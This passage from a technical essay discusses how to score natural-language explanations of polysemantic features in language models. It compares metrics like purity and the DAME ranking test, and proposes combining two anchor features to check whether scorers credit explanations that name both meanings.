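The combination of scores can indicate what is wrong with a description. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Texts about belts didn't activate it, so clarity was low, while purity was high because the activating passages contained the word. A description that names only one of a feature's two meanings should have high clarity and low purity.

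Whether purity is low depends on which meaning activates the feature more strongly. The team calculates purity like the meta-AUPRC described earlier, but ranks passages by activation and counts as correct those that show the concept. For "Arabic script" and the feature with 60 Arabic and 40 base64 passages, the results would be as follows.

| Order of activations | Purity |
|---|---|
| All the base64 passages are stronger | 0.39 |
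| Strength is unrelated to meaning | About 0.62 |
| All the Arabic passages are stronger | 1 |

So purity reveals the missing meaning in the first two cases but not in the third, where the strongest activations are the most misleading.

Purity still adds useful information in practice. Puri and colleagues applied FADE to another team's descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B neurons. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and their purity was worse. In Gemma 2 2B, SAE latents had higher purity than neurons (0.69 against 0.61), which agrees with the finding that SAEs reduce mixing.

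To validate the ratings, the team compared several models with GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini, which they used for most of the work, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it and 45% of those it rated as partly containing it. This shows that a cheaper model can imitate a more expensive one, but not that either model's ratings are correct. Checking the ratings against character codes for Arabic or a word list for "belt" would have tested their correctness directly.

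*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, from October 2026, starts from an ideal in which each feature represents one concept and each concept has one feature. It calls such features atomic interpretable units. One of its examples is a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of text would probably contain neither, so an explanation that names only Socrates would seem perfect. (Most detection tests avoid this extreme case by including activating passages on purpose.)

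The paper proposes a test called DAME. It gives a language model a feature's explanation and three passages, one each with high, medium and low activation, and asks it to rank them by activation. Only a fully correct order counts, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the quarter of features that contribute most to total activation scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The paper concludes that these dominant features are less likely to have a single meaning. The gap is small and could also have another cause. A feature that is equally active every time "short" appears has only one meaning, but no explanation could help anyone rank its passages.

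Ranking can also favour an incomplete explanation. Suppose the 100 passages for the Arabic and base64 feature are sorted by strength, and all 60 Arabic ones come first. DAME sets aside the top 20 for writing the explanation. It then draws the high and medium passages from the other 40 Arabic ones, and the low passages from the weakest 20 base64 ones. A reader given "Arabic script" will correctly put base64 last and guess the order of the other two, and so be right 50% of the time. A reader given "Arabic script or base64" has to guess the whole order and will be right 17% of the time. The fuller explanation would reach 50% only if it also said that the feature responds more strongly to Arabic.

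DAME is better validated than the other three methods because part of its validation uses known answers. On artificial activations built from 128 concepts, the dominant features matched a single concept significantly less cleanly than the rest in 71 of 105 SAEs. This comparison, which involved no language model, supports the claim about dominant features, but it doesn't test the scoring of explanations on real text.

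### Combining two anchors

A researcher can test a scorer on two meanings without giving up external checks by combining two anchors into one artificial feature. If the Arabic feature has activation $a_t$ on token $t$ and the base64 feature has $b_t$, the combined feature has

$$c_t = \max(a_t, b_t)$$

Both anchors should come from the same model, and the researcher should rescale them to a similar typical strength before combining them. Each also needs a complete reference explanation, which rules out a base64 feature that covers only part of base64 because of feature splitting. The external check for the combination is whether either rule is satisfied.

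Suppose the test has 60 Arabic and 40 base64 passages that activate the combined feature, and 100 passages that don't. Of the 100 that don't activate it, 50 are English prose, 20 are DNA, and 30 are Russian or hexadecimal. A perfect reader would get these scores.

| Explanation | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script or base64 | 1 | 1 |
| Arabic script | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Base64 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
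| Arabic script or DNA | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Anything except English prose | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The last row shows why the choice of inactive passages matters. Its vague explanation already has a higher F1 than "Arabic script". If all the inactive passages were English prose, the vague explanation would tie with the correct one on both metrics.

A scorer passes if it ranks the first explanation highest. If it gives that explanation only 0.8, the external check will show whether it rejected the base64 passages, which would mean that it did not apply the second half of the explanation. Scorers are known to handle long explanations poorly, as the low score for the experts' account of "so far" showed.

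The test needs a control, because a scorer that always prefers the longer explanation would pass. The researcher should also score "Arabic script or base64" on the Arabic anchor alone, including some base64 passages that don't activate it. The longer explanation should score lower than "Arabic script" there.

The mixture is worth varying too. If base64 made up only 5% of the activating passages, an explanation that left it out would lower a perfect reader's balanced accuracy by only 0.025, and random variation between draws could easily hide that drop.

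Fifty anchors make 1,225 pairs. At the prices quoted earlier, scoring five explanations for each pair on 100 passages would cost about $36 in total by detection and $220 by simulation. The combined features could also test PRISM and NeuronScope, since the correct number of meanings for each feature is two.

A combined feature resembles a real polysemantic one in that its concepts are unrelated, one can be stronger or more common than the other, and a vague explanation can seem to cover both. But real polysemantic neurons are usually messier. They may respond to many things, some with no clear description, and nobody knows how many in advance. One concept can also lower the activation produced by another, which can't happen in a combined feature because it takes the maximum of its two halves. And because the model doesn't contain the combined feature, nobody can test how the model uses it.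 A scorer's success on combined features would therefore be only weak evidence that it works on real neurons, but failure on two clean concepts would be a strong reason to distrust it on messier mixtures.

None of the four projects described here ran this test. The closest is an analysis in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that uses the same artificial activations as its validation of DAME. For each feature, the paper found the best-matching single concept and the best-matching pair joined by "or", then measured both matches on new data. Dominant features had an average correlation of 0.62 with the pair and 0.45 with the single concept. For the other features, the figures were 0.36 and 0.27. Features that respond to either of two concepts therefore seem to be common in these SAEs. But the analysis involved no written explanations, so it can't show whether a scorer would rate an explanation that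 names both concepts higher than one that names only one.
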